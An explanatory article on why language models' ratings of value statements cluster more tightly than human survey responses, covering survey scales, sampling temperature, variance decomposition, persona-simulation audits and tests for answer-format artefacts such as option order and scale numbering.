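# Why language models' ratings of value statements vary less than people's, and how to test the explanations

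## How people and language models are asked to rate value statements

Social scientists measure people's values mostly with questionnaires. A respondent reads a sentence such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" and picks a point on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Researchers now give the same sentences and scales to large language models, the text-producing systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some want to know which values a model expresses, and others hope models can replace human respondents, who are slow and expensive to survey. Both groups find that people's ratings of one sentence usually spread over the scale, while a model's ratings, collected over many runs, usually cluster on one or two points.

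The model's ratings may bunch together because it holds moderate views, because it answers every time as the same person, or because the rating procedure turns varied answers into one number. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of both the questionnaire and the model.

### Value statements and their scales

A value statement is a sentence expressing a moral, political or personal value, which a respondent rates for agreement or importance. It has no correct answer, so the variety of the ratings is part of what researchers use a survey to record. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as beliefs about desirable goals or conduct that hold across situations, guide people's choices and are ranked by importance. GESIS, a German social science institute, gives that definition in its guide to the Schwartz scale used in the European Social Survey.

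The World Values Survey, an academic programme that interviews samples of people around the world, included the statement "It is a duty towards society to have children" in its 2017–2021 questionnaire. An interviewer reads it out, and the respondent agrees strongly, agrees, neither agrees nor disagrees, disagrees or disagrees strongly. The interviewer does not offer "don't know" but records it if the respondent volunteers it. In the American data, respondents used every point on the scale. The World Values Survey's *Duty towards society to have children (Q37)* (2024), a catalogue entry for those data, reports that of 2,596 people interviewed, 78 agreed strongly, 194 agreed, 872 neither agreed nor disagreed, 821 disagreed, 610 disagreed strongly and 21 gave no answer. These are raw counts, not estimates for the country.

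Schwartz asks about values less directly, by having respondents read a description of a person and rate how much that person is like them, rather than whether they agree. One example in Schwartz (2021), *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, is "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", which is meant to capture the value of conformity. Schwartz's reasoning is that people who have never put their values into abstract words can still recognise them in somebody else. The scale has six labelled points. In the European Social Survey version, four of them (from "very much like me" to "a little like me") are on the favourable side, because respondents in Schwartz's pretests used that side more often and the extra points let researchers distinguish among them.

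The sentence about authority comes from Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), whose 30 scored items cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate it by choosing strong, moderate or slight disagreement or slight, moderate or strong agreement, coded 0 to 5. There is no middle option, so undecided respondents have to choose a side. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, included a similar sentence about children and authority in their revised questionnaire, but asked respondents to rate how well it describes them, from 1 to 5. They dropped the agree–disagree options after survey researchers pointed out problems with them. One well-known problem is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature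 review, contrasts "Do you agree or disagree that your health is good?" with "How good or bad is your health?", which respondents can answer without agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

The five-point agreement scale goes back to the American psychologist Rensis Likert, who published the idea in 1932. Its usual options are "strongly disagree", "disagree", "neither agree nor disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", which researchers number 1 to 5. The numbers give the order of the options, but averaging them assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and respondents may not see it that way. The direction of the numbering also varies. In the World Values Survey, 1 means "agree strongly", so anyone comparing its scores with those from a scale on which 5 means "strongly agree" has to reverse one set first.

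A person may choose the middle option (3), "neither agree nor disagree", after weighing both sides and finding them equal, out of indifference, or because it is the easiest way to get past the question. These reasons can't be distinguished from the rating alone, whether it comes from a person or a model.

### How a model arrives at a number

A model receives the statement and the scale as text, called the prompt. A typical prompt, from Kirgis (2025), *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, described a small wrong, a girl laughing at a schoolmate who forgets her lines in a play, and listed five codes from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). Kirgis told the model to respond with only a code on the first line and allowed a comment on the next. Asking for a number or an option from the scale is called direct rating. The alternative is to let the model answer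 in ordinary sentences and to place the text on the scale afterwards.

The model uses the prompt to calculate a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The relevant tokens here are the digits on the rating scale. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. If "4" has a probability of 0.94 and "3" has 0.06, about 94 runs in 100 will produce a 4.

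Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. Write p_i for the probability of option i at temperature 1. At another temperature T the probability becomes

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the options. Values of T below 1 exaggerate the lead of the favourite, and values above 1 shrink it. In the example just given, a temperature of 2 would turn 94 to 6 into roughly 80 to 20, and a temperature of 0.7 would turn it into 98 to 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest token, so that every run gives a four, small numerical irregularities aside. The order of the options never changes. A higher temperature makes unlikely ratings more frequent, but it gives the model no new reason to hold a different opinion.

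When a provider discloses the probabilities, a researcher can see the distribution directly. Kirgis multiplied each of the three most likely scores by its probability and added the products, which for the example gives 4 × 0.94 + 3 × 0.06 = 3.94. For models without available probabilities, Kirgis averaged ten separate queries. This is a sensible way to estimate an average, but it can easily miss the spread. A model with the example's probabilities has about a 54% chance of answering 4 in all ten queries (0.94 to the tenth power). An average also hides how the answers are distributed. On a scale from 0 to 4, a mean of 2 could come from ten twos or from five zeros and five fours.

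Reasoning models write out their working before they give a rating. Chance affects every token of the working, and the finished working may almost determine the rating. The probabilities for the rating digit in a single run can therefore be far more concentrated on one digit than the ratings from many complete runs. To measure how much the ratings vary, a researcher has to repeat the whole process, including the working.

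Studies differ in how they repeat the questions. Kirgis sent each question separately, so that no answer could influence the next. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave their models all 57 items of a Schwartz questionnaire at once, over hundreds of runs, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. This is closer to how a person answers a questionnaire, because the model's earlier answers remain in its context while it produces the later ones. It also suits their question, which is whether a model resembles one person within a conversation and a population across many conversations.

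With a fixed prompt, only the random draws differ between runs. A persona prompt changes the respondent by instructing the model to answer as a described person. Rozen and colleagues tried several kinds of persona prompt, including a name with a title; a combination of age, gender, occupation and hobby; and a value important to that person.

It also matters whether the prompt goes to a base model or an assistant. Developers create a base model by training it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Given a half-completed survey form, a base model continues it in a way that resembles the training text, which many people with many opinions wrote. Nothing in this training singles out one of them as the respondent. In post-training, developers train the model on examples of good replies, and then usually on feedback that makes the replies preferred by human raters or a scoring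 program more likely. This produces an assistant that follows instructions and keeps up a fairly steady character. When somebody asks an assistant how far it agrees with a statement, "you" refers to that character, whereas for a base model "you" could be almost anyone.

### A puzzle with three explanations

Suppose that 100 people rate the statement about authority on a five-point scale, where 5 means "strongly agree". Twelve choose 1, 21 choose 2, 24 choose 3, 28 choose 4 and 15 choose 5. A researcher then puts the statement to an assistant in 100 separate conversations and gets 94 fours and 6 threes. These invented numbers illustrate the pattern that needs explaining. The averages are less than a point apart, at 3.13 for the people and 3.94 for the assistant, but a third of the people disagree with the statement, while the assistant never gives a rating below 3.

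One explanation is that the model holds moderate views. For example, if it thinks respect for authority is good within limits, it reports that view accurately by choosing 4, "agree". On this account, the ratings vary little because the opinions themselves are moderate. Low variation alone doesn't show moderation, though, because ratings clustered at 5 vary as little as ratings clustered at 3 but are not moderate.

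According to the default-stance explanation, the model answers as one fixed respondent whose settled answers may lie anywhere on the scale. This respondent agrees mildly about authority but might choose the most extreme option every time on cruelty to animals. The 100 runs are then more like one person with a good memory answering 100 times than 100 people answering once, so the answers would vary little.

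A measurement artefact, by contrast, comes from how researchers ask for ratings, record them or compare them. The model may tend to choose the digit 4, or the next-to-last option in a list, regardless of the statement. Asking for only a number may remove qualifications that differ from run to run. A low temperature may hide other options to which the model assigns substantial probability. Researchers may also mistakenly compare the differences among people with the differences among repeats of a single prompt.

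A pile of fours fits all of these. To separate them a researcher has to change something and see whether the ratings move.

| What the researcher changes | Moderation predicts | A default stance predicts | A measurement artefact predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording: reverse the statement or make it more extreme | Mild ratings when reversed; disagreement with extreme claims on either side | Ratings that follow the meaning, strong wherever the settled answer is strong | The same number as before, even where it now means the opposite |
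| Answer format: renumber the options, remove the midpoint or ask for a written answer | A mild view in every format | The same view in every format, mild or strong, with little variation | A different favourite option, or a wider spread |
| Respondent: tell the model to answer as someone else | Ratings that lean that person's way but stay mild | That person's ratings, strong ones included, with little variation between runs | Ratings that hardly move, although written answers in the same role differ |

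Some of these predictions separate the explanations better than others. Take the reversed statement "Children do not need to learn respect for authority". A model's rating should move from 4 to 2 whether it has a mild opinion or a mild default stance. If the rating stays at 4, the model has agreed with a claim and its opposite, so the scale is the more likely cause. Reversal is therefore a good way to detect an artefact, but it does little to distinguish moderation from a default stance. To do that, a researcher needs statements on which a model with a default stance would have strong views, and versions of one statement that range from timid to extreme.

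The table assumes that a model given a persona prompt can set aside its usual answers. If it does so only in part, those answers will still influence its ratings. It would then rate authority too high when playing an anarchist and too low when playing a drill sergeant, which would look like moderation. A persona that doesn't change the ratings is also hard to interpret, because the model may know too little about the person to predict their answers.

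Evidence for one explanation also doesn't rule out the others. Suppose the researcher lets the same assistant answer in words, places the answers on the scale, and finds 70 fours, 20 threes and 10 twos. The original answer format had reduced the variety. But the ratings still vary much less than people's, and a fairly moderate default stance could account for much of the remaining gap. All three explanations can be true of the same model on the same statement, and how much each contributes may differ between statements and models. A researcher can hope to estimate each one's contribution by changing one thing at a time and then several together, in case the effect of the format depends on the role or the wording.

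## Measuring the gap: which spread to compare and how large it is

A researcher has to measure the gap before testing any explanation for it. In the invented example about authority, the people's ratings have a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of how far ratings lie from their average) of 1.25, and the assistant's have an SD of 0.24. Much of the people's SD comes from disagreement between people, while the assistant's ratings all come from a single respondent answering 100 times, so these figures don't show that the assistant varies about a fifth as much as people do.

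### Splitting the variance into parts

Variance, the square of the SD, has the advantage that its parts add up. Suppose that several respondents rate several statements, and that each of them does so more than once. If everybody rates everything equally often, then

total variance = V(statements) + V(people) + V(repeats)

V(statements) is the variance of the statements' average ratings. V(people) is the variance of the respondents' average ratings of one statement, averaged over the statements. V(repeats) is the variance of one respondent's repeated ratings of one statement, averaged over respondents and statements.

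Take two people, Anna and Ben, who rate two statements in March and again in April.

| Statement | Anna, March | Anna, April | Ben, March | Ben, April | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children need to learn respect for authority | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Neighbours should help each other | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The statement averages, 3 and 4, each lie half a point from the overall average of 3.5, so V(statements) is 0.25. On authority, Anna averages 1.5 and Ben 4.5, which gives a variance of 2.25. On neighbours, Anna averages 4.5 and Ben 3.5, which gives a variance of 0.25. V(people) is the mean of these two variances, 1.25. Each rating lies half a point from that person's own average for the statement, so V(repeats) is 0.25. The three components add up to 1.75, which is the variance of all eight ratings pooled.

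Anna's own averages for the two statements are three points apart, but the statement averages are only one point apart, because Ben ranks the statements the other way round and his difference partly cancels hers. The spread of one respondent's ratings across statements can therefore differ from the spread of the statement averages. The part that cancels is called the person-by-statement interaction. Here it is Anna's particular coolness towards authority, beyond her general tendency to give high or low ratings. In the sum above, the interaction belongs to V(people), where it makes up 1.0 of the 1.25. The spread of one respondent's ratings across statements also includes it.

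In real surveys this interaction is large. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, analysed a public dataset in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. They removed each question's average and split up the remaining variance. Only 6.4% came from some people answering higher than others overall. The interaction accounted for 54.8%, and the other 38.8% came from changes between the two occasions.

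### One model's repeats are not a population

The most common error in this research is to compare the variation across one model's repeated answers with the variation between people, as the opening example did. The best-known early results make this error easy to fall into. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. The studies came from Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated well-known experiments with thousands of participants. They ran each study about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, using prompts that described no particular respondent.

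In six of the 14 studies, GPT-3.5's answers to at least one central question barely varied. In all 1,030 runs, it judged it impermissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people, which 17% of the Many Labs 2 participants had found permissible. It preferred a kiss from a favourite film star to $50 in cash in all 520 runs, whereas people had split almost evenly. When asked for its politics, it chose the most conservative option in 99.6% of runs. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect because the model answered contested questions about as uniformly as people would answer 2 + 2. They applied the label wherever at least 99% of runs agreed.

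Some of these answers depended heavily on the order of the options. When Park and colleagues reversed the order, at least 90% of runs still gave the same answer for six of the nine uniform answers they checked. The political answer reversed, with 99.3% of runs now choosing the most liberal option. GPT-3.5 had picked the last option in both orders.

The model's answers did vary on some questions. On the other version of the trolley problem, where the agent diverts the trolley onto a different person, 36% of runs called the act permissible. The questionnaire that produced the uniform political answer also asked how relevant various concerns are to right and wrong. Among runs that had called themselves liberal, all from one model with one prompt, scores varied much less than human liberals' scores on fairness (SD 0.26 against 0.67) but slightly more on purity (1.08 against 0.94).

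Park and colleagues made the right comparison for testing whether runs of a model can stand in for participants. But it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 is more consistent than a person, since someone who thinks it wrong to push the man would presumably also say so every time. In a follow-up that came closer to comparing people, they gave the model random combinations of demographic details, such as a black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree. All 982 runs still called the push impermissible, a judgment on which real people disagree.

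The closest human equivalent of repeated runs is a retest, in which the same person rates the same statement again. If the 38.8% that Ahn and colleagues found also held for the statement about authority, a typical person's repeated ratings would have an SD of about 0.78 (the square root of 0.388 × 1.55, where 1.55 is the people's variance). The assistant's SD of 0.24 would then be a bit under a third of the human figure instead of a fifth, so the gap would be smaller but still there. A retest is an imperfect match for repeated runs because some people really change their minds in four weeks, and most would remember their answers after ten minutes. Neither can happen when a model starts each run in a fresh conversation.

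Retests matter for comparisons between people, too. Each person's single answer contains a lasting difference from other people and some noise. If a model reproduced every person's lasting opinion perfectly and added no noise, the SD of its ratings on these data would be only about 0.78 times the human SD (the square root of 0.612). Ahn and colleagues report a median ratio of 0.58 for the model they tested on the same dataset. The simulated people were therefore too alike, but roughly half of the gap between 0.58 and 1 is retest noise, which no description of a person could supply. Elsewhere, the ratios were 0.63 and 0.49 in two collections of social-science experiments and 0.99 in an American political survey. The 0.99 figure rests on four questions and on predictions that other researchers had produced with GPT-3, an early model.

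### What an SD can hide

An average close to the end of the scale leaves little room for variation. On a scale from 1 to 5, no rating x lies below 1 or above 5, so (5 − x)(x − 1) is never negative. Multiplying out gives x² ≤ 6x − 5. Averaging both sides over all ratings, whose mean is m, and subtracting m² gives

variance ≤ (5 − m)(m − 1)

On a 1–5 scale, the SD can be as large as 2 when the mean is 3, but at most 0.87 when the mean is 4.8. Reaching 0.87 would take 95% fives and 5% ones. A more ordinary mix with the same mean, 80% fives and 20% fours, has an SD of 0.4. On a scale from a to b with mean m, the maximum variance is (b − m)(m − a), and the maximum SD is its square root.

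Suppose a model condemns cruelty to animals with an average of 4.8, while people average 4.2. The model's ratings will almost certainly have the smaller SD, partly because its condemnation is stronger. A researcher can allow for this by comparing statements with similar averages, or by dividing each variance by the largest variance possible at that average. Dividing does not fully solve the problem, because a respondent with a firm opinion tends to have both an extreme average and little variation, and the two are part of the same finding. In the authority example, the limit does not explain the small SD, since the assistant's mean of 3.94 would permit an SD of 1.77 and the actual one is 0.24.

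Variance can also be high when almost all answers fall on one or two points. This happened when Park and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how much blame a company chairman deserves for knowingly causing harm as a side effect of a business decision. The scale ran from 1 ("no blame") to 7 ("a lot of blame"). Of the 4,000 people who answered the question in Many Labs 2, 49% chose 7, 24% chose 6, 15% chose 5 and the rest chose lower points. All 520 runs of GPT-3.5 chose 7, so the variance was zero. With the options in reverse order, 94% of runs chose 7 and 6% chose 1. This raised the variance to about 2.0, compared with roughly 1.5 for people, although hardly any run used the five points in between.

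Entropy reveals the difference. It measures, in bits, how evenly the answers are shared among the options:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of answers that went to option i. If every answer is the same, H is 0. If five options get a fifth of the answers each, it reaches its maximum of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The American answers to the World Values Survey's statement on the duty to have children come to 1.98 bits. On the chairman's blame people reach nearly 2 bits (out of a possible 2.81 on seven points), and the reversed GPT-3.5 answers 0.33.

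Entropy has its own limitation, because it ignores how far apart the options are. The invented assistant's 94 fours and 6 threes have an entropy of 0.33 bits, the same as GPT-3.5's 94% sevens and 6% ones, even though the minority answer is one point away from the majority in the first case and six points away, the full length of the scale, in the second. Since each measure misses differences that the other detects, a careful study reports both, along with the mean and preferably the full distribution.

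### An audit that measured all three kinds

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026) is unusual in having figures for all three kinds of spread. Its human data come from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items on their work performance, work engagement and attitudes to workplace change. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė described 100 of these employees to each of 37 language models, giving details such as age, gender, education, job level and sector, along with the employee's own ratings of how intense and how personally relevant the recent changes had been. Each model answered as each employee once, covering all 68 items in a single reply.

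Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also instructed the models in the prompt to use the full scale and not to give socially desirable answers. They added these instructions after trial runs in which several models kept choosing the middle of the scale. Any narrowing they found therefore remained after a first attempt to prevent it.

They measured how much each respondent's ratings, real or simulated, varied between statements. Across the 68 items, a real employee's ratings had an average SD of 1.19, and a simulated employee's 0.79. All 37 models had a smaller SD than the people, by between 0.16 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 0.53 (Claude Opus 4.8). Real employees chose an end point of the scale for 27% of items and the midpoint for 21%. The models chose end points less often, by 22 percentage points on average, and the midpoint 17 points more often.

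The 1.19 for a person's spread across the questionnaire depends partly on the mixture of scales, because the engagement items have seven points and the others five. It also includes the interaction and the retest noise, since each employee answered each item once. The models faced the same mixture of scales, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it does not show that the models differentiate less between the statements themselves.

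The simulated employees also differed less from each other than the real employees did. The median model's standard deviation between people was 0.55 times the human value on a typical work-performance item and 0.47 times on engagement items.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran 30 of the employee descriptions 20 times on each of 31 models and examined the ratings of one item, "I don't like changes". The 30 real employees' ratings had an SD of 0.83: eight chose 1, thirteen chose 2, eight chose 3 and one chose 4. The simulated employees' average ratings had an SD of 0.55, averaged over the models, and the 20 repeats for any one simulated employee had an SD of 0.21. Averaging over 20 runs reduces random variation, but the real employees' ratings are single answers. A better comparison with 0.83 is therefore about 0.59 (the square root of 0.55² + 0.21²), which includes the variation between repeats.

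The models varied a great deal around these figures. GPT-5.4 mini answered 2 in 552 of 560 runs, whichever employee it was simulating. Its average of 1.99 was close to the employees' 2.07, so comparing averages alone would not have revealed that its simulated employees were practically identical. Gemini 3 Flash used all five points, and its simulated employees varied more than the real ones, with an SD of 0.95. But it was following a single line in the description, giving a strong dislike of change to anyone who had rated the changes as personally irrelevant. Its ratings had almost no relation to the same 30 people's real answers, so the wider spread did not reflect how those people differed.

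There is no human figure comparable to the 0.21 because the employees were asked only once. For whole scales, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė took a human figure from published retest studies. They used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between respondents rather than between repeats. The published human value was 0.78 and the median model's was 0.87, though models ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 and eight of the 31 fell below the human value. The simulated people differed less from one another than real people did, so the median model's higher share means that the variance between its repeats was smaller than people's by an even larger factor.

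Agreement between repeated runs applies only to the prompt that produced it. *How many prompts, models, and runs* (2026), a tutorial on using models to score language learners' replies, explains this with generalizability theory, a statistical method for dividing the variance of ratings among its sources. If one wording of a prompt makes a model consistently harsher, or leads it to rank the replies differently, the same thing happens in every run, so the runs agree and don't reveal the effect of the wording. Only testing other prompts, and other models, reveals it. In the Lithuanian data, the item averages differed by 0.05 points between two repeats of the same 30-person panel, but moved by 0.26 points when Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė switched the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English.

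They also tried to remove the narrowing. Instructing six models to answer with the natural variability of a real person, including extremes, raised the SD across items from 0.82 to 0.99, nearly half the way to the human SD of 1.19. Showing the models three real employees' answers as examples barely changed it (0.81). Changing the temperature did not clearly affect how closely the models' answers resembled people's overall, but only three of the five models in that test allowed the temperature to be changed, and the resemblance score combined several properties besides spread.

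Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit is good evidence that models playing described people give ratings that vary too little, but weaker evidence about how much too little when the subject is values. One item, "I don't like changes", is fairly close to a value statement because it reports a preference on which people legitimately differ. Most of the other items are further away. An employee who rates their own performance is reporting on something that happened, and a model that knows only the employee's age, job and sector has no way of finding out. The middle of the scale is then a sensible guess, but this reason for choosing it applies much less when a model gives its own view of respect for authority. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also warn that the narrowing might be specific to work psychology.

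### Where models separate the statements more than people do

Ratings of stereotypes show a different pattern. In *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), 23 models wrote about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. The researchers found 1,580 pairings of personal characteristics that appeared together unusually often, such as women with administrative jobs. They then asked 247 people in Britain to rate, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", whether these pairings reinforce harmful stereotypes, and collected about eight human ratings per pairing. The 23 models did the same task without a persona and rated every pairing three times.

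The models disagreed with each other less than the people did on a given pairing, with an average SD of 0.61 against 1.00. But the average ratings of the pairings varied more for the models, with an SD of 0.76 against 0.59. The true difference between these last two figures is probably larger. Only about eight people rated each pairing, so chance alone would give the human averages an SD of about 0.36 (1.00 divided by the square root of 7.9). Removing that variance leaves a human SD of roughly 0.47. The same correction barely changes the models' figure, because 23 models rated each pairing and they disagreed less.

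Squaring the two uncorrected SDs and adding them gives a rough total variance, as in the sum for Anna and Ben, except that repeats and disagreements are combined here. The total SD is about 1.16 for people and 0.97 for models. Differences between pairings account for about a quarter of the variance in people's ratings and about three fifths in the models'. So the models' ratings vary less overall, but a larger share of their variation depends on what they are rating.

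This doesn't necessarily contradict the Lithuanian result, in which the models' ratings varied less from statement to statement, because the two studies measured different spreads. The Lithuanian figure is the spread of one respondent's ratings, which includes that person's individual likes and dislikes. The *StereoTales* figure is the spread of averages, in which those individual likes and dislikes cancel out. People who disagree strongly can each separate the pairings sharply and still produce averages close to the middle, as Anna and Ben did. Le Jeune and colleagues don't report how widely an individual person's ratings ranged, so their data don't show whether a single model separates the pairings more than a single person does.

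Their models also avoided only the top of the scale. Both groups gave the lowest rating about 14% of the time, but the models gave the highest in 1.7% of cases and the people in 5.2%. The models mostly gave fours in place of the missing fives. A general habit of staying near the middle would have made ones rarer too. These ratings are more direct evidence about values than reports on one's own work performance, though whether a pairing does harm is partly a question of fact. To limit disagreement, Le Jeune and colleagues chose human raters who all lived in Britain and were mostly white. A more mixed panel would probably have disagreed more, which would make the models' spread look even narrower by comparison.

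Kirgis compared models' moral judgments with people's by giving models from six companies vignettes of small wrongs. The vignettes came from an existing set of 116, which earlier researchers had put to a nationally representative sample of Americans. The models ranked the types of wrong much as people do. On average, they were harsher than people about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions of liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and violations of sanctity. The largest gap was on disloyalty. The pattern differed by company, with OpenAI's models especially lenient about disloyalty. Within most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the American averages.

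These are differences between averages, so they don't show whether models vary less than people on any one vignette. The set includes some breaches of mere convention, such as refusing to give up an old rotary phone. Apart from xAI's and Meta's, the models rated these at about 0, "not at all wrong", which was below the human average. Being harsher than people about cruelty but more lenient about convention would widen the gap between a model's highest and lowest ratings, as it did in *StereoTales*. An average near 0 on a scale from 0 to 4 also means that a model's repeated ratings of the same vignette must be nearly identical. At an average of 0.05, the SD cannot exceed 0.44.

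### Which kinds of narrowing are well established

The best-supported claim is that when a model plays a series of described people and gives direct ratings, those simulated people usually differ from each other less than real people do. This holds for the Lithuanian employees and for three of the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined. It also holds for subjects close to values. In *AI as Respondent*, Peng, Aassve and Cavalli gave five models profiles of real respondents in China and the United States and had them rate how ideal described families were. The models' ratings had a variance of 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people's ratings. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 47 language models and several other systems on four survey scales, cites earlier research that found low variance on World Values Survey items and a bias that varied by topic.

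The size of this narrowing is much less certain, and it depends on what the model is told about the people. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents from participants in the European Social Survey and compared their answers with the real ones on 15 questions about topics such as immigration, redistribution, religion and authority. The descriptions included the participants' personal values. Calculated from the reported figures, the variance of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers was about 0.89 of the human variance, and that of GPT-5-mini's about 0.64. The corresponding SD ratios are 0.94 and 0.80, well above the ratios of about a half for the Lithuanian employees. But the descriptions accounted for far more of the variance in the models' answers (70% for Gemini and 73% for GPT-5-mini) than in the answers of the people described (19%).

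It is also well established that a model given the same prompt again mostly repeats itself, although the weakest performers in the Lithuanian retests were exceptions. A model probably repeats itself more than a person would, but the evidence for this is less direct. Suchecki and Florès put the variation between runs at 12% of the human variance that the description left unexplained, or about a tenth of all human variance. In the retest data of Ahn and colleagues, the corresponding human share was nearly two fifths. Taken at face value, these shares imply that a model's repeated answers would have about half the SD of a person's. But the two shares come from different questions and different people, and the Lithuanian audit compared its models' intraclass correlations with human retests from other studies. None of these studies tested both people and models twice on the same value statements.

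Models do not generally show a narrower spread between statements than people do. When models simulated employees, their answers varied less across a work questionnaire than people's did, but when models rated stereotypes as themselves, their average ratings were further apart than people's. Anyone who calls a model's values "compressed" based on one such figure should say whether the figure describes one respondent's answers or a set of averages.

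Nearly all of these numbers come from direct rating. It is still unclear how many would hold if the models answered in words, as in semantic similarity rating, and what causes the narrowing where it occurs. In the one test of an instruction meant to undo the narrowing, almost half of the missing spread across items came back. That is reason enough to look at the answer format before drawing conclusions about what a model values.

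## Testing whether the answer format causes the narrowing

A researcher can test whether the answer format narrows a model's ratings by changing one feature of the format while keeping the statement, the model and any persona the same. If the ratings then shift or spread out, the format affected the original result. A wider spread needs further checking, however, because several common corrections add variation unrelated to opinions.

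### Option labels and their order

Suppose a prompt lists five options from "A. Strongly disagree" to "E. Strongly agree". A researcher can change only the letters, or keep the letters and reverse the options so that "A" means "Strongly agree". If the model's answers reflect an opinion, it will choose the option with the same meaning each time. If it keeps answering "A" or choosing the first option listed, it is responding to the format.

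Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, ran the order test on 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Their 25 questions came from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey of facts such as schooling, income and health insurance. They presented the options in many orders and recorded the probability each model gave each letter. With k options, a model unaffected by the letters gives "A" an average probability of 1/k. Every model deviated substantially from that, and the smaller ones tended to give the same letter whichever option it stood for. The preference for "A" persisted even when "A" was not the first option, whereas people tend to favour options near the top of a list.

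Averaging over all the orders of the options cancels such preferences. After this averaging, base models gave each option about the same probability on every question, even on whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but were still spread more evenly across the options than the census population's.

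An even division can mislead a researcher who is looking for spread. On a five-point scale it has a mean of 3 and an SD of 1.41, more than the 1.25 of the people in the authority example. The model would appear to have varied opinions centred on a moderate one, when it has no opinion at all. Reversing the order just once is enough to create a false midpoint, as these three invented models show (5 always means "strongly agree"):

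| What the model does | Rating with "strongly disagree" first | Rating with "strongly agree" first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Always picks the fourth option | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Always picks "neither agree nor disagree" | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the last model chose the midpoint. The other two average 3 because any position averages 3 with its mirror image. Averaging would have made GPT-3.5 look centrist, even though it chose the most conservative option in one order and the most liberal in the other.

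Averaging also weakens real opinions. Suppose a model gives its settled answer v in a share q of runs and picks the first option in the rest. Over the two orders,

average = q × v + (1 − q) × 3

If v is 5 and q is 0.6, the model averages 3.4 with "strongly disagree" first, 5 with "strongly agree" first, and 4.2 overall, so a strong opinion looks mild. The difference between the two orders is 4 × (1 − q), here 1.6. A researcher can solve this for q = 0.6, then use either order's average to find v = 5. Studies should therefore report the results for each order separately before averaging them.

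The wording of the options matters too. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which asked models World Values Survey questions, reports that they consistently preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important" and avoided "rather important" regardless of its meaning. To test for this, a researcher can swap in near-synonyms while keeping the order and number of options the same. If the answers move away from a scale point when only its label changes, their concentration there was weak evidence of the models' values.

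Some clumsy prompt wordings make little difference. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) corrected a prompt that had introduced a question about confidence as one about agreement. After the correction, one model matched 340 real respondents slightly better, and two other models matched them slightly worse.

### The number and range of scale points

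Renumbering the scale is a simple way to test whether a model is biased towards a particular digit. If the options run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, "agree" changes from 4 to 3. A model that mildly agrees should now answer 3, while a model that is biased towards the digit 4 will still answer 4, which now means "strongly agree".

To compare scales of different lengths, a researcher converts each rating x on a scale from a to b into (x − a)/(b − a), so that every scale runs from 0 to 1. Some ratings will still differ between scales because each view is rounded to the nearest available point. For example, a view at 0.7 becomes 0.75 on a five-point scale and 0.5 on a three-point scale. Only shifts larger than this rounding suggest an artefact of the answer format.

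Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five current models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, score news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity, using 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed decimals or only whole numbers, and were either centred on zero or free of negative numbers. Changing one feature of the scale moved the converted scores by about 0.10 on average and put about 20% of texts into a different third of the scale. Adding detailed scoring criteria made almost no difference, and more reasoning reduced the shifts only slightly.

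Rounding explains some of this. Switching between decimals and whole numbers moved scores by 0.146 on three-point scales but only 0.078 on 21-point scales. Rounding can't explain the change in toxicity ratings, though. The models placed 12% to 22% of comments in the most toxic third when the scale allowed decimals and had no negative numbers, but 47% to 52% when it was centred on zero. Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treated zero as "not toxic", which left only the upper half of the scale for every degree of toxicity. Importance ratings could be distorted in the same way, because the lowest level of importance is none at all, whereas agreement has a natural opposite.

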